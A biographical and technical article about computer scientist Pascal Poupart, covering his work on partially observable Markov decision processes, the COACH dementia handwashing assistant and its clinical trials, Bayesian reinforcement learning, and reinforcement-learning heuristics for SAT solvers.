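# Pascal Poupart: from a Toronto thesis on planning under uncertainty to Waterloo and the Vector Institute

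## Education, and the problem of acting without seeing everything

Pascal Poupart is a Canadian computer scientist who works on algorithms that choose actions under uncertainty. He is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under Canada's national AI strategy, at the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), in its profile *Pascal Poupart*, says he is best known for algorithms for decision processes and their practical uses, such as helping people with dementia through daily activities. Poupart, in *Pascal Poupart's Homepage*, instead names reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) from rewards received while acting. The two overlap heavily, since a reinforcement learner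 usually has to discover the details of the decision process it works in.

### Three degrees and one supervisor

Poupart earned a B.Sc. in mathematics and computer science at McGill University in 1998, an M.Sc. in computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2000, and a Ph.D. in computer science at the University of Toronto in 2005. His master's thesis dates from 2000, but UBC's *CS Theses & Dissertations 2001* lists his graduation date as May 2001. Craig Boutilier supervised both graduate degrees, and Poupart probably moved from Vancouver to Toronto because Boutilier had. Boutilier taught at UBC from 1991 and returned in 1999 to Toronto, where he had done his doctorate, according to *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*. Poupart did some of his master's research as a visitor at Toronto, so he seems to have followed his supervisor there before finishing his master's.

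Both theses are about the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent that must act over time without seeing the true state of the world. Boutilier had worked on POMDPs before. His 1996 paper with Poole, *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, addressed how people wrote such problems down. The classic algorithms, from operations research, needed a list of every possible state of the world, and that list doubles with each yes-or-no fact added.

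Boutilier and his UBC colleague David Poole used the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Five facts describe its world: whether it is raining, whether the robot has its umbrella, whether the robot is wet, whether the user wants coffee, and whether the user has coffee. These give 32 possible states, but most of the facts are irrelevant to most questions. Only the first three affect whether the robot is wet after a trip to the shop. A table of those three would need eight rows, but a decision tree needs only four leaves, because a wet robot stays wet, a dry robot with an umbrella stays dry, and rain matters only to a dry robot without one. Boutilier and Poole wrote the actions, observations and rewards as small trees like this inside a Bayesian network (a graph of which variables influence which). They then changed a standard solution algorithm to ignore irrelevant distinctions between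 states. Poupart's two theses start from the same idea.

Poupart's doctoral thesis at Toronto was *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2005). Richard Zemel, Fahiem Bacchus and Christina Christara sat on the committee. The external examiner was Michael Littman, one of the inventors of the Witness algorithm, whose limits Poupart discusses in the thesis. Jesse Hoey, who read an early draft, was then a postdoctoral researcher working jointly in computer science and at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute, according to Boutilier in *Craig Boutilier's Current and Recent Students*. Poupart started his next job before he received the degree. His speaker page at VideoLectures, *Pascal Poupart*, lists him as an assistant professor at Waterloo from August 2004.

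### What goes into a POMDP

Poupart opens the thesis with the example of a device that talks an elderly person with memory loss through a daily task. Its cameras and microphones are noisy, and no camera can show what the person intends. The person may ignore a prompt, but a prompt that achieves nothing now may still reveal what sort of user the person is, which helps later. A device that prompts at every step to be safe will irritate the person it is meant to help. A thermostat has none of these problems, since it can switch the heating on below one temperature and off above another.

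A POMDP has eight components, and each of those difficulties has a place among them:

- A set of states S. A state covers everything relevant about the world, such as whether the tap is on and how tired the user is.
- A set of actions A, here the prompts, including the option of staying silent.
- A set of observations, meaning whatever the sensors can deliver.
- Transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a): how likely the world is to move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
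- Observation probabilities Pr(z | a, s′): how likely the agent is to observe z after taking action a and landing in s′.
- A reward function R(s, a), which gives a number to each action in each state and so puts conflicting goals on one scale.
- A horizon h, the number of steps to plan for, which may be infinite.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps in the future counts for γᵏ of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%.

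The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. If it could always determine the exact state from its observation, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A person's reaction to a fifth prompt surely depends on the four before it, so Poupart puts whatever still matters about the past into the state. He treats unknown parts of the model the same way. If the device does not know the user's temperament, temperament becomes another hidden part of the state, and the device learns about it while acting. This can always be done, but it makes the state space larger, which is one of the two things that make POMDPs hard.

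### Keeping track of a belief

Since the agent cannot see the state, it carries a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. After action a and observation z, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = C · Pr(z | a, s′) · Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum uses the old belief to calculate the probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and C rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

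Suppose a tap is either on or off, and an agent gives "on" a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure). Its last action did not affect the tap, so the probability is still 0.7 before it reads its sensor, which is right 95% of the time. If the sensor reads "on", the weights are 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 for on and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for off. Dividing 0.665 by their total, 0.68, gives a new belief of about 0.98 that the tap is on. If the sensor reads "off", the weights are 0.035 and 0.285, and the belief falls to about 0.11. An "on" reading followed by an "off" reading returns the belief to exactly 0.7, because the two readings cancel.

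The agent's action affects the belief through the sum. Suppose the agent had just given a prompt that gets a closed tap opened half the time and never leads anyone to close an open one. The belief that the tap is open would first rise from 0.7 to 0.85, and a reading of "off" would then lower it to about 0.23, compared with 0.11 without the prompt.

The new belief contains everything in the past that is relevant to the next decision, so the agent can discard the history. Boutilier and Poole note that this can be viewed as converting the problem into a fully observable one whose states are beliefs. But there is a continuum of beliefs, even with a single tap.

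Updating a belief can also take a lot of computation, because a belief over n yes-or-no variables can need 2ⁿ numbers, and the agent may have to revise them all between one action and the next. Poupart's master's thesis, *Approximate value-directed belief state monitoring for partially observable Markov decision processes*, addressed this problem. Xavier Boyen and Daphne Koller had already proposed reducing the work by splitting the variables into groups and treating the groups as independent, with the split chosen so that the approximate belief stays close to the true one. Poupart argued that the approximation should be judged by how much reward the agent loses by acting on it, rather than by its closeness to the true belief.

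*Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, which Poupart wrote with Boutilier in the same period, includes a factory example that shows how much the two targets can differ. One machine stamps four parts, and if it is faulty, all four are more likely to be bad. Parts 1 and 2 then go on separately, and no decision depends on both, though their faults are strongly correlated. Parts 3 and 4 have only weakly correlated faults, but they go into the next machine together, and if both are bad the cost is 2,000.

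If the stamping machine is faulty with probability one half, treating parts 3 and 4 as independent lowers the probability that both are bad only slightly, from 0.625% to 0.5625%. Yet with the paper's reward figures, this raises the estimated value of processing the pair from its true value of about 2.3 to about 3.55, above the 3.3 for rejecting it. The agent therefore processes the pair and loses 1.0 in expectation. Ignoring the much stronger correlation between parts 1 and 2 loses no expected reward, but by all three standard distance measures that Poupart and Boutilier tried, that was the correlation to keep. Poupart and Boutilier also drew 1,000 prior distributions at random, and in 520 cases an agent that kept only the correlation between parts 1 and 2 took a wrong action.

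They built this seven-step example to make the point, so it is weak evidence of how often real problems behave this way. Working out which correlations are safe to drop was also slow. In the worst case, it could mean a quadratic increase in the time needed to solve the POMDP, though it only had to be done once, before the agent started acting. A follow-up, Poupart and Boutilier's *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs*, has two faster search procedures, but with looser guarantees on the error. All of this work assumed that the POMDP had already been solved.

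### Too many policies, too many states

Solving it means finding a good policy, which can take several forms. For a short horizon, it can be a tree that gives a first action and then a next action for each possible observation. It can also be a finite state controller, a small graph whose nodes give actions and whose edges follow observations. The graph can contain loops, so the controller can run forever, and the agent only has to follow edges and never computes a belief. A policy can also map beliefs to actions, but then the agent must update its belief at every step, which can be too slow even when planning went well. Poupart gives the example of a car maker that can spend months computing an autopilot's policy, while the autopilot itself has to react to traffic in real time.

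The first obstacle is the number of possible policies. If there are N trees for k steps, the number for k + 1 steps is the number of actions times N raised to the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 trees for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five.

Most of these trees are useless, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik found in the 1970s how to identify them. A tree's value at a given belief is the average of its values in the individual states, weighted by the belief. In a two-state world, each tree's value is therefore a straight line when plotted against the belief, and the best achievable value at any belief is the height of the highest line there. A planner can discard any tree whose line is never the highest. The classic algorithms either prune such trees or try not to generate them. The number of remaining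 trees can still grow exponentially with the number of observations and doubly exponentially with the horizon, even in a world with only two states. Poupart considers this growth the more important of the two obstacles.

The second is the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million states, so each line in the two-state picture becomes a list of that many numbers, and so does the belief.

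The difficulty has a formal basis, since finding an optimal policy for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists. If they are right, any planner that guarantees the best policy will, on some problems, need time that grows faster than any polynomial, and a faster computer will only slightly increase the size of the problems it can solve. Even finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best is NP-hard in general. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy beats a given value.

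These are all worst-case results, which matters to Poupart's argument because some classes of POMDP are much easier than the general problem. The Witness algorithm can do each step of its planning in polynomial time on one such class, though he concedes that most real-world problems are not known to belong to it. He expected real problems to have other kinds of structure, and in particular that many would have simple policies nearly as good as the best one.

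Poupart estimates that the algorithms available when he started could handle at most about ten thousand states. He puts the limit for the best of those that exploited no structure at roughly 1,000 states and optimal policy graphs of roughly 1,000 nodes, and he calls such problems toys. Among methods that searched directly for a small controller, policy iteration tended to build controllers that grew exponentially. Gradient ascent was efficient but could get stuck on a mediocre controller that no small change would improve, and the searches designed to avoid this became impractical beyond about 30 nodes.

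The most promising recent work, by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, planned only for beliefs that the agent could reach from its starting point. Poupart reports that this did very well in practice, because a small set of plans is often enough for those beliefs, but it did not reduce the number of states. Methods that compressed the state space did not narrow the range of policies, and could not solve problems much larger than toy examples.

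## The doctoral thesis: planning with 33 million states

Poupart concluded that a planner had to overcome both obstacles at once. His thesis presents a new method for finding small policies and another for shrinking the state space. He then built three planners that each do both.

### Improving a small controller

Bounded policy iteration searches for a good finite state controller while keeping the number of nodes low. It modifies an older algorithm, Hansen's policy iteration. Both start by computing V(n, s), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in node n with the world in state s. Hansen's algorithm then generates new nodes from the current ones. A candidate node is an action plus a choice of which current node to go to after each observation. Tiger-grid, a standard robot maze problem, has 5 actions and 17 observations, so even a two-node controller has 5 × 2¹⁷ = 655,360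 candidates.

Hansen's algorithm can delete an old node only if a single other node is at least as good in every state. Poupart saw that it could delete more nodes if the controller could choose at random. Suppose an old node is worth 4 in both states of a two-state world. One candidate is worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another is worth the reverse. Neither can replace the old node alone, since each is worse in one state, but a coin toss between them is worth 5 in both. Poupart proves that if at every belief at least one node in a group beats the old node, some fixed mixture of the group beats it in every state.

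Bounded policy iteration looks for the mixture directly, without listing the candidates. It takes one node n at a time, leaves the others as they are, and solves a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The quantity is δ, the amount by which the node's value rises in every state. For each state s, the program requires:

V(n, s) + δ ≤ Σₐ c(a) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(z | a, s′) · c(a, z, n′) · V(n′, s′)

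The second sum runs over all actions, next states, observations and next nodes. Solving the program gives the numbers c. Here c(a) is the probability of taking action a, and c(a, z, n′) is the probability of taking a and then moving to node n′ if the observation is z. The c(a) must add up to 1, and for each action and observation the c(a, z, n′) must add up to c(a). The right-hand side is therefore the value of the new, randomized node. For the two-node tiger-grid controller, this program has only 176 variables.

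If δ is positive, the algorithm gives the node the new probabilities. It then recomputes the values and repeats the process until no node improves. At that point, each node has a belief at which one more step of planning would gain nothing. That belief keeps the node from improving, because the program has to raise the node's value by the same amount everywhere.

The solver also returns the blocking belief, which the algorithm uses to avoid staying stuck. It looks one step ahead to the beliefs it can reach from there. If one more step of planning would help at one of them, it adds a node that does best at that belief. This improvement can then lead to improvement at the blocking belief. Poupart concedes that without this step, his method could get stuck in more places than gradient ascent.

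The escape matters in problems where an algorithm can get stuck on a safe but poor policy. In one called Heaven and Hell, an agent is in one of two nearly identical mazes, with a reward and a penalty in opposite places, and can pay a priest to find out which maze it is in. The best possible score is 8.64. Gradient ascent never learned to pay the priest and scored 0. Hansen's algorithm scored 4.06 after 24 hours with 15,003 nodes, while bounded policy iteration reached 7.7 in 35 seconds with 60 nodes.

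On four more standard benchmarks, Perseus, a planner by Matthijs Spaan and Nikos Vlassis, scored at least as high as Poupart's method every time and ran faster on three. Poupart took the running times for Perseus from its inventors' papers, so the hardware differed. His method's clearest advantage was on a game of tag, where it needed 17 nodes and 250 seconds, compared with 280 value vectors and 1,670 seconds for Perseus, but scored slightly lower.

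### Keeping only what predicts reward

Bounded policy iteration still stores a value for every state at every node, so it cannot handle large state spaces. Value-directed compression addresses this by extending an idea from Poupart's master's work, that a belief matters for its effect on reward. An agent choosing between policies only has to predict their rewards, so it can discard any part of its belief that does not help it predict them.

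The compression multiplies the belief, written as a row of probabilities, by a matrix F. This matrix has one row for each state and one column for each number that the agent keeps. Nothing is lost if F satisfies two linear conditions:

R = F · R̃

T(a, z) · F = F · T̃(a, z), for every action a and observation z

R lists the reward in each state, and T(a, z) holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and observing z after action a. R̃ and T̃ are their smaller counterparts. The first condition lets the agent calculate its current reward from the compressed belief. The second lets it calculate the next compressed belief as well, so it never needs the full one again. By induction on the number of steps, every policy therefore has the same value in the small problem as in the original.

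Poupart finds F by Krylov iteration, a standard technique from linear algebra. The algorithm starts with R as the first column of F. It then multiplies each column by every T(a, z) and adds the product as a new column unless it is a weighted sum of the existing ones. When no product adds a column, F is the smallest linear compression that loses nothing.

The compression can do more than merge identical states. In the thesis's made-up example, the states "yes", "maybe" and "no" have the rows (8, 0, 0), (4, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 8). The middle row is the average of the other two, so the compressed problem treats "maybe" as an even chance of "yes" and "no".

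How far a problem shrinks depends on its structure. Krylov iteration reduced the coffee-fetching robot's 32 states to 7 dimensions, and an automated travel agent's 433 states to 31. It could not reduce the 128 states of a network of seven computers. For such cases, Poupart stopped the iteration early and kept only the columns that the others approximated worst. The network then needed about 50 dimensions for a nearly optimal policy. This method also failed on the four maze benchmarks where he had compared his planner with Perseus, because the calculations became numerically unstable.

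### Three combinations

Perseus begins by acting at random and collecting the beliefs it reaches. It then goes through them in rounds, computing a better plan for a belief only if no plan from the current round has already raised that belief's value. One new plan often raises the value of many beliefs, so the set of plans stays small. Perseus also doesn't need to solve linear programs.

Two of the thesis's three planners run on a compressed problem, one using bounded policy iteration and the other Perseus. If F has negative entries, a change that looks like an improvement in the compressed problem can make the real policy worse. Poupart avoids this by adding a constant to all the rewards, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

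The third planner, symbolic Perseus, does not use value-directed compression. It stores the values in algebraic decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches can merge, so states with the same value share one entry. If a diagram grows too large, the planner also merges states with similar values. For the beliefs, it uses Boyen and Koller's independence approximation, whose standard of accuracy Poupart had criticized in his master's thesis.

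### Keeping a network running

The first large test problem was a network of up to 25 computers. Each machine fails with probability 0.1 at every step, or 0.333 if a neighbour is down. The administrator earns a reward of 1 for each working machine and 2 for each working server. Rebooting a machine subtracts 2.5 from the reward and pinging it subtracts 0.1. Only these two actions give any information about the machine's status, and that information is 95% accurate. With 25 machines, the network has 2²⁵ states, or about 33.6 million.

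Without compression, bounded policy iteration, Perseus and symbolic Perseus all ran out of memory. The compressed versions of bounded policy iteration and Perseus worked with 250 dimensions. Their main competitor was a simple rule that picked the machine most likely to be down, rebooted it if that probability exceeded 0.8, and otherwise pinged it if the probability exceeded 0.15.

In the "3legs" layout with 25 machines, compressed bounded policy iteration earned 164.8 on average and compressed Perseus 162.6, against 152.3 for the rule and 147.1 for doing nothing. In the "cycle" layout, where the machines form a ring, the rule scored slightly higher, with 152.3 against 151.4 and 148.0 for the two planners. The planners' lead in the 3legs layout shrank as the network grew, from about 20 points with 16 machines to 12.5 with 25. The rule's thresholds may partly explain this, because Poupart had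 tuned them on the 25-machine networks. A few hours of computing produced a modest gain over the rule in the 3legs layout and none in the cycle layout.

### COACH, a handwashing assistant

The second test was closer to real use. Poupart worked with the Intelligent Assistive Technology and Systems Lab at the University of Toronto to design a POMDP controller for COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home), a working version of the prompting device from the thesis's opening example. COACH was built for handwashing, with a camera above the sink. Jennifer Boger of that lab supplied the probabilities. She, Poupart, Jesse Hoey, Alex Mihailidis and others presented the approach in 2005 in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*.

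The thesis's model has 33,454,080 states, 23 actions and 12 observations. A state covers the position of the hands, whether the water is running, the steps completed, the recent prompts, and two hidden traits of the person: level of dementia and general responsiveness. The 12 observations combine six hand positions with two states of the tap. The camera identifies the hand position correctly 85% of the time, and the tap observation is 95% accurate. If someone follows prompts quickly, for instance, the system assigns a higher probability to a low level of dementia.

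The system earns a reward of 100 when the person finishes the task and 3 for each new step. A prompt subtracts between 1 and 3, with more specific prompts subtracting more, and calling the caregiver subtracts 70. The system should therefore call for help only when the person is unlikely to finish without it.

Poupart compared six policies, averaging the reward over 500 simulated runs:

| Policy | Average reward | Computing time (seconds) |
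|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Perseus | 39.1 | 128,490 |
| Planner that ignores partial observability | 37.6 | 167 |
| Always call the caregiver | 25.0 | 0 |
| Compressed bounded policy iteration | 18.1 | 126,410 |
| Compressed Perseus | 17.8 | 90,834 |
| Never prompt | 13.2 | 0 |

Poupart says these state spaces are three orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier test problems. Symbolic Perseus found the best policy of the six, but it took almost 36 hours to gain 4% over a planner that finished in under three minutes. The faster planner solves the problem as if the state were visible, then acts on whichever state is most likely. It does well because little of the state is hidden, since the prompts already given are always known and the camera is fairly accurate. No policy can earn more than 49.6, the value of the best policy for an agent that sees everything. There may have been room for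 improvement, but it is unclear how much, because an agent relying on the camera may not be able to get near that figure.

Poupart's own method, value-directed compression, failed on this task. Both planners that used it did worse than always calling the caregiver, though their policies had looked reasonable in the compressed problem. Doubling the number of dimensions to 500 did not help. His explanation is that value-directed compression has to preserve the value of every possible policy, including the bad ones, while the decision diagrams only have to represent the planner's current policy.

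The results on the networks had been the opposite, because the total reward there is a sum over machines, which value-directed compression can exploit and decision diagrams cannot. So none of the three planners did well on both problems, and a user would have to know which kind of structure a problem had before choosing a planner.

### Trials with patients

COACH was later tested with a smaller model in a long-term care facility in Toronto. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a POMDP with 207,360 states, about 160 times fewer than in the thesis. Symbolic Perseus still took 42 hours to solve it. The paper appeared in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2010, according to Poupart's list of *Publications*, and an earlier paper on the system won a best paper award in 2007.

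In simulation, the policy again had only a small lead over a set of hand-written thresholds. Its score, weighted by how common the designers expected each type of user to be, was 4.8, compared with 4.6 for the thresholds and 2.9 for acting on the most likely state. Hoey and colleagues found neither difference significant. With real users the policy earned 3.74, nearly 80% of its simulated score, so the model matched reality fairly well, at least as judged by the one person who annotated the videos.

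The clinical results are in a 2008 paper by Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*. Six people completed the study, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver helped as usual for two weeks, COACH took over for the next two, then the cycle repeated.

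With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed on average 4.9 of the five steps without a caregiver's help, up from 4.4. They needed about 60% fewer interactions with the caregiver. A table in the paper gives 66%, but the figures for individual participants fit the lower number. Nearly all of the drop came from two people. One went from about two interactions per wash to none, and the other from 4.1 to 1.3. Two others had hardly needed help before, and the fifth kept skipping the soap and ignored the machine's prompts, though she would listen to a human. The participant with severe dementia completed more steps herself but needed as much help as before, about 15 interactions per wash.

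Mihailidis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the device rather than to practice, because performance fell when they took COACH away and recovered when they brought it back. However, the caregiver's role changed too. In the weeks without COACH, she stood by and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, while in the weeks with it, she left the room and normally came back only when the system called her. That change could explain some of the drop in interactions. The prompts had a limited effect. Across all six participants, raters counted 30 steps completed correctly in response to a prompt and 253 ignored prompts.

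COACH missed 10.9% of the participants' errors and gave prompts in 26% of the cases where the person was doing fine. Of its 152 false alarms, 107 concerned the soap. The results are encouraging about feasibility, but with six participants and no separate control group, the study provides little evidence of how large a benefit to expect.

Later POMDP solvers overtook the thesis's methods, partly by concentrating on the beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach, and partly by planning during execution instead of computing a whole policy in advance. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, simulates possible futures before each action and could play a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states.

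## Waterloo and Borealis AI, 2004 to 2020

Poupart has worked at the University of Waterloo since August 2004, rising from assistant to full professor. His own biography gives no dates for the promotions. *Expert profile*, an undated page from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC), lists him as an associate professor and mentions his work on chatbots, so he probably still held that rank in the mid-2010s.

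The planning algorithms in his thesis needed someone to supply every probability in advance. COACH, the handwashing assistant, could infer which of several types a user belonged to, but its designers had fixed how each type would behave. His first major project at Waterloo dropped the assumption that these probabilities were known in advance.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

Reinforcement learning is the standard approach when the probabilities are unknown, but most methods need many trials, so researchers mostly ran them in simulation. But a prompting device has to learn from a real person, who suffers the consequences of each experiment. In *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2006), Poupart, Nikos Vlassis (University of Amsterdam), Jesse Hoey (Toronto) and Kevin Regan (Waterloo) looked for a way to learn with as little experimenting as possible.

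They built on a formulation that Michael Duff had described in 2002, which makes the unknown transition probabilities, θ, part of the hidden state. The agent can see the ordinary state s but never θ, so the problem becomes a POMDP and the agent keeps a belief about θ. When action a takes it from s to s′, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = k · b(θ) · θ(s, a, s′)

Here θ(s, a, s′) is the unknown probability of the transition that just happened, and k rescales the result. If the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, the update only adds 1 to the count for that transition. Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for "the user follows the prompt" and 1 for "the user ignores it". After the user follows three prompts and ignores one, the counts are 4 and 2, so the agent expects the user to follow the next prompt with probability 2/3.

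The value of the best policy then satisfies:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, b, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′, b′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and b′ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing that transition. For an agent that only exploits what it already knows, the equation would have b in place of b′. The agent would still update its belief after each transition, but it would never choose an action in order to learn.

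An invented example shows how the substitution reduces reward. An assistant has two steps left, with no discounting. At each step it can prompt, which earns 1 if the person responds, or take a safe action that always earns 0.52. The person responds with an unknown probability p, and the assistant considers all values of p equally likely. A prompt initially earns 0.5 on average, so the exploiting agent takes the safe action twice, earning 1.04 and learning nothing about p. A better plan is to prompt once, then prompt again if the person responds and take the safe action otherwise. A first success raises the expected chance of a second to 2/3, so this plan is worth ½ × (1 + ⅔) + ½ × 0.52, or about 1.09. Solving the equation produces this plan without a separate rule for when to experiment.

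For a given p, the plan earns p(1 + p) + 0.52(1 − p), which is p² + 0.48p + 0.52. The paper's main theorem is that the value of every finite plan is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. The proof is by induction. A plan with no steps left is worth 0, which is a trivial polynomial. Each extra step multiplies polynomials by unknown probabilities and adds the results, which gives another polynomial. The agent averages each plan's polynomial over its belief and follows the plan with the highest average. These polynomials replace the straight lines used in the two-state POMDP.

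The resulting algorithm, BEETLE, extends the Perseus planner. At every step, the number of terms in a polynomial can grow by a factor equal to the number of states, so BEETLE repeatedly approximates the polynomials with weighted sums of functions from a fixed set. In the experiments, all planning was done beforehand and took between two minutes and a little over two hours. Choosing an action afterwards took less than 0.3 seconds.

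Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE on two small problems. In the first, a chain of five states, one action earns 2 and returns the agent to the start, while the other earns nothing until the agent reaches the far end, where it earns 10. With probability 0.2 the agent "slips" and performs the opposite action. The second was a simplified handwashing task with nine stages, in which the system could see the stage but did not know how the user would behave. The scores are average total rewards over 1,000 steps:

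| Problem | Unknown parameters | BEETLE | Exploiting only | Discretized POMDP | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3,650 | 3,642 | 3,661 | 3,677 |
| Chain | 2 | 3,648 | 3,257 | 3,651 | 3,677 |
| Chain | 40 | 1,754 | 3,078 | out of memory | 3,677 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1,146 | 1,133 | 1,149 | 1,153 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 1,082 | 991 | 990 | 1,153 |
| Handwashing | 270 | 385 | 297 | out of memory | 1,083 |

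The upper bound is the score of an agent that knows the true probabilities. The discretized POMDP allows only 100 values for each unknown distribution and is solved with Perseus.

BEETLE's clearest success was on the handwashing problem with eight unknowns, where it beat both alternatives by about 9%. On the chain problem with 40 unknowns, it scored little more than half as much as the agent that never explored on purpose. It did poorly there because it plans in advance, and no plan it could compute was good for every set of probabilities still possible.

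Poupart and his co-authors argue that complete ignorance is rare in practice, and that a designer can start the agent with a more informed belief. When they centred the initial belief on the true probabilities, the score rose to as much as 3,656 on the hardest chain problem and 1,056 on the hardest handwashing problem. The test was generous, since real designers would not know those probabilities. The improvement was also erratic. On the chain problem, a moderately confident belief gave a score of 3,453 and a more confident one only 2,034. Although the theorem is general, the algorithm was useful only for problems with a handful of unknowns.

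Poupart and Vlassis extended the method in 2008 to agents that cannot see the ordinary state either. Such an agent doesn't know which count to raise, so its belief becomes a mixture of many Dirichlet distributions. *Publications* also lists a series of papers with Kee-Eung Kim, starting in 2011, on POMDPs with constraints, in which the agent must keep an expected cost below a limit while maximizing reward. In 2017 Poupart, Kim and two co-authors combined such constraints with Bayesian reinforcement learning.

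### Choosing variables in a SAT solver

Poupart won his competition prizes for SAT solvers that used a simpler kind of reinforcement learning. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Engineers use these solvers to look for errors in hardware and software.

The solver picks a variable, gives it a value and works out what follows. If this makes part of the formula false, the solver traces the conflict to the assignments that caused it. It then adds a new condition, or "learnt clause", that prevents the same conflict, undoes some assignments and continues. The order in which it picks variables strongly affects how long it takes. From 2001 the dominant rule for choosing variables was VSIDS, which gives each variable a score that rises when the variable is involved in a conflict and decays over time.

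Jia Hui Liang, Vijay Ganesh, Poupart and Krzysztof Czarnecki, all at Waterloo, instead treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. Their first version, in *Exponential Recency Weighted Average Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers* (2016), solved about 16.1% more problems than VSIDS in the solver MiniSat and 5.6% more in another, Glucose. It used the bandit algorithm's updating rule, but its rewards did not measure anything the solver was trying to maximize.

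Later that year Liang, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Learning Rate Based Branching Heuristic for SAT Solvers*, supplied such a measure. A variable's learning rate is the share of learnt clauses that it helps to produce while it has a value. Suppose the solver assigns a variable after learning 100 clauses and unassigns it after 105. If the variable helped to produce the 101st and 104th, its learning rate is 2/5. That number, r, is the reward, and it updates the variable's score Q:

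Q ← (1 − α) · Q + α · r

The solver always picks the unassigned variable with the highest Q. Older rewards count for less and less, because a variable's usefulness changes during the search. The weight α starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.06 over the first 340,000 conflicts.

Unlike BEETLE, this method does not plan its exploration, but it still explores because the solver cannot pick a variable that already has a value and because each choice forces values on other variables, which then earn their own rewards. The final version, learning rate branching (LRB), also gives extra credit to variables that only just missed being part of a learnt clause, and it cuts the score of every unassigned variable by 5% after each conflict, which keeps the search from jumping around the formula.

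Liang and colleagues tested LRB on 1,975 problems from earlier SAT competitions, where it outperformed both VSIDS and their own first version. After they added LRB to CryptoMiniSat, that solver did better than Glucose and came close to Lingeling, another leading solver.

The team won two tracks of the 2016 SAT Competition. The University of Waterloo (2016) named its members as the four authors and Chanseok Oh. Their solver MapleCOMSPS won the main track and came second in the application track, behind its variant MapleCOMSPS_LRB. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) report in *SAT Competition 2016* that MapleCOMSPS solved 203 of the 500 main-track problems, one more than the runner-up, Riss.

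The prizes also don't measure LRB alone, because MapleCOMSPS combined it with VSIDS. The team notes this on its MapleSAT site and adds that the experiments in the paper used each method alone, which makes them the better evidence. In 2017 MapleCOMSPS came second in the main track and the no-limits track. MapleSAT became the default SAT solver in the 2018 version of the computer algebra system Maple.

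The team also studied why some rules for picking variables work better than others. *An Empirical Study of Branching Heuristics* (Liang, Govind and colleagues, 2018) compared seven and found that the better ones tend to produce more learnt clauses per decision. This pattern fits the idea behind LRB, although seven rules is a small sample. The paper is an abridged version of one that was runner-up for best student paper at the 2017 SAT conference.

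Machine learning remained part of the Maple solvers. *MapleSSV SAT Solver for SAT Competition 2021* (Nejati, Chowdhury and Ganesh, 2021) describes a solver that controls restarts with a bandit method. It chooses its starting point with Bayesian moment matching, an approximate form of Bayesian updating that Poupart had applied to other problems from 2016 onward.

### Collaborators and students

Jesse Hoey was Poupart's most regular collaborator in these years. They had worked together on COACH in Toronto. Hoey later joined the Waterloo faculty and received tenure in July 2013, according to the University of Waterloo's *Dean's Message* (2013). Poupart and Hoey wrote several papers with Marek Grześ on small finite state controllers, including one on running POMDP policies with little energy.

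Between 2005 and 2008, Poupart also worked with Jason Williams and Steve Young on spoken dialogue systems, which suit POMDPs because the system can never be sure what the caller said. He worked with James Tung and Mathieu Sinn on walking frames with sensors and on monitoring people with Alzheimer's disease. One study with Tung used mobile phone GPS to measure how far patients moved around.

Several younger researchers also wrote papers with him:

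- Laurent Charlin worked on finding hierarchies in planning problems automatically. The University of Toronto's *Alumni* page lists him, like Poupart, among Craig Boutilier's former doctoral students.
- Omar Zia Khan worked on explaining to users why a decision process recommends a particular action.
- Han Zhao worked on sum-product networks, a type of probabilistic model designed so that a computer can answer questions about it quickly.
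- Jia Hui Liang, first author of the SAT papers, was a doctoral student at Waterloo when the team won its prizes.
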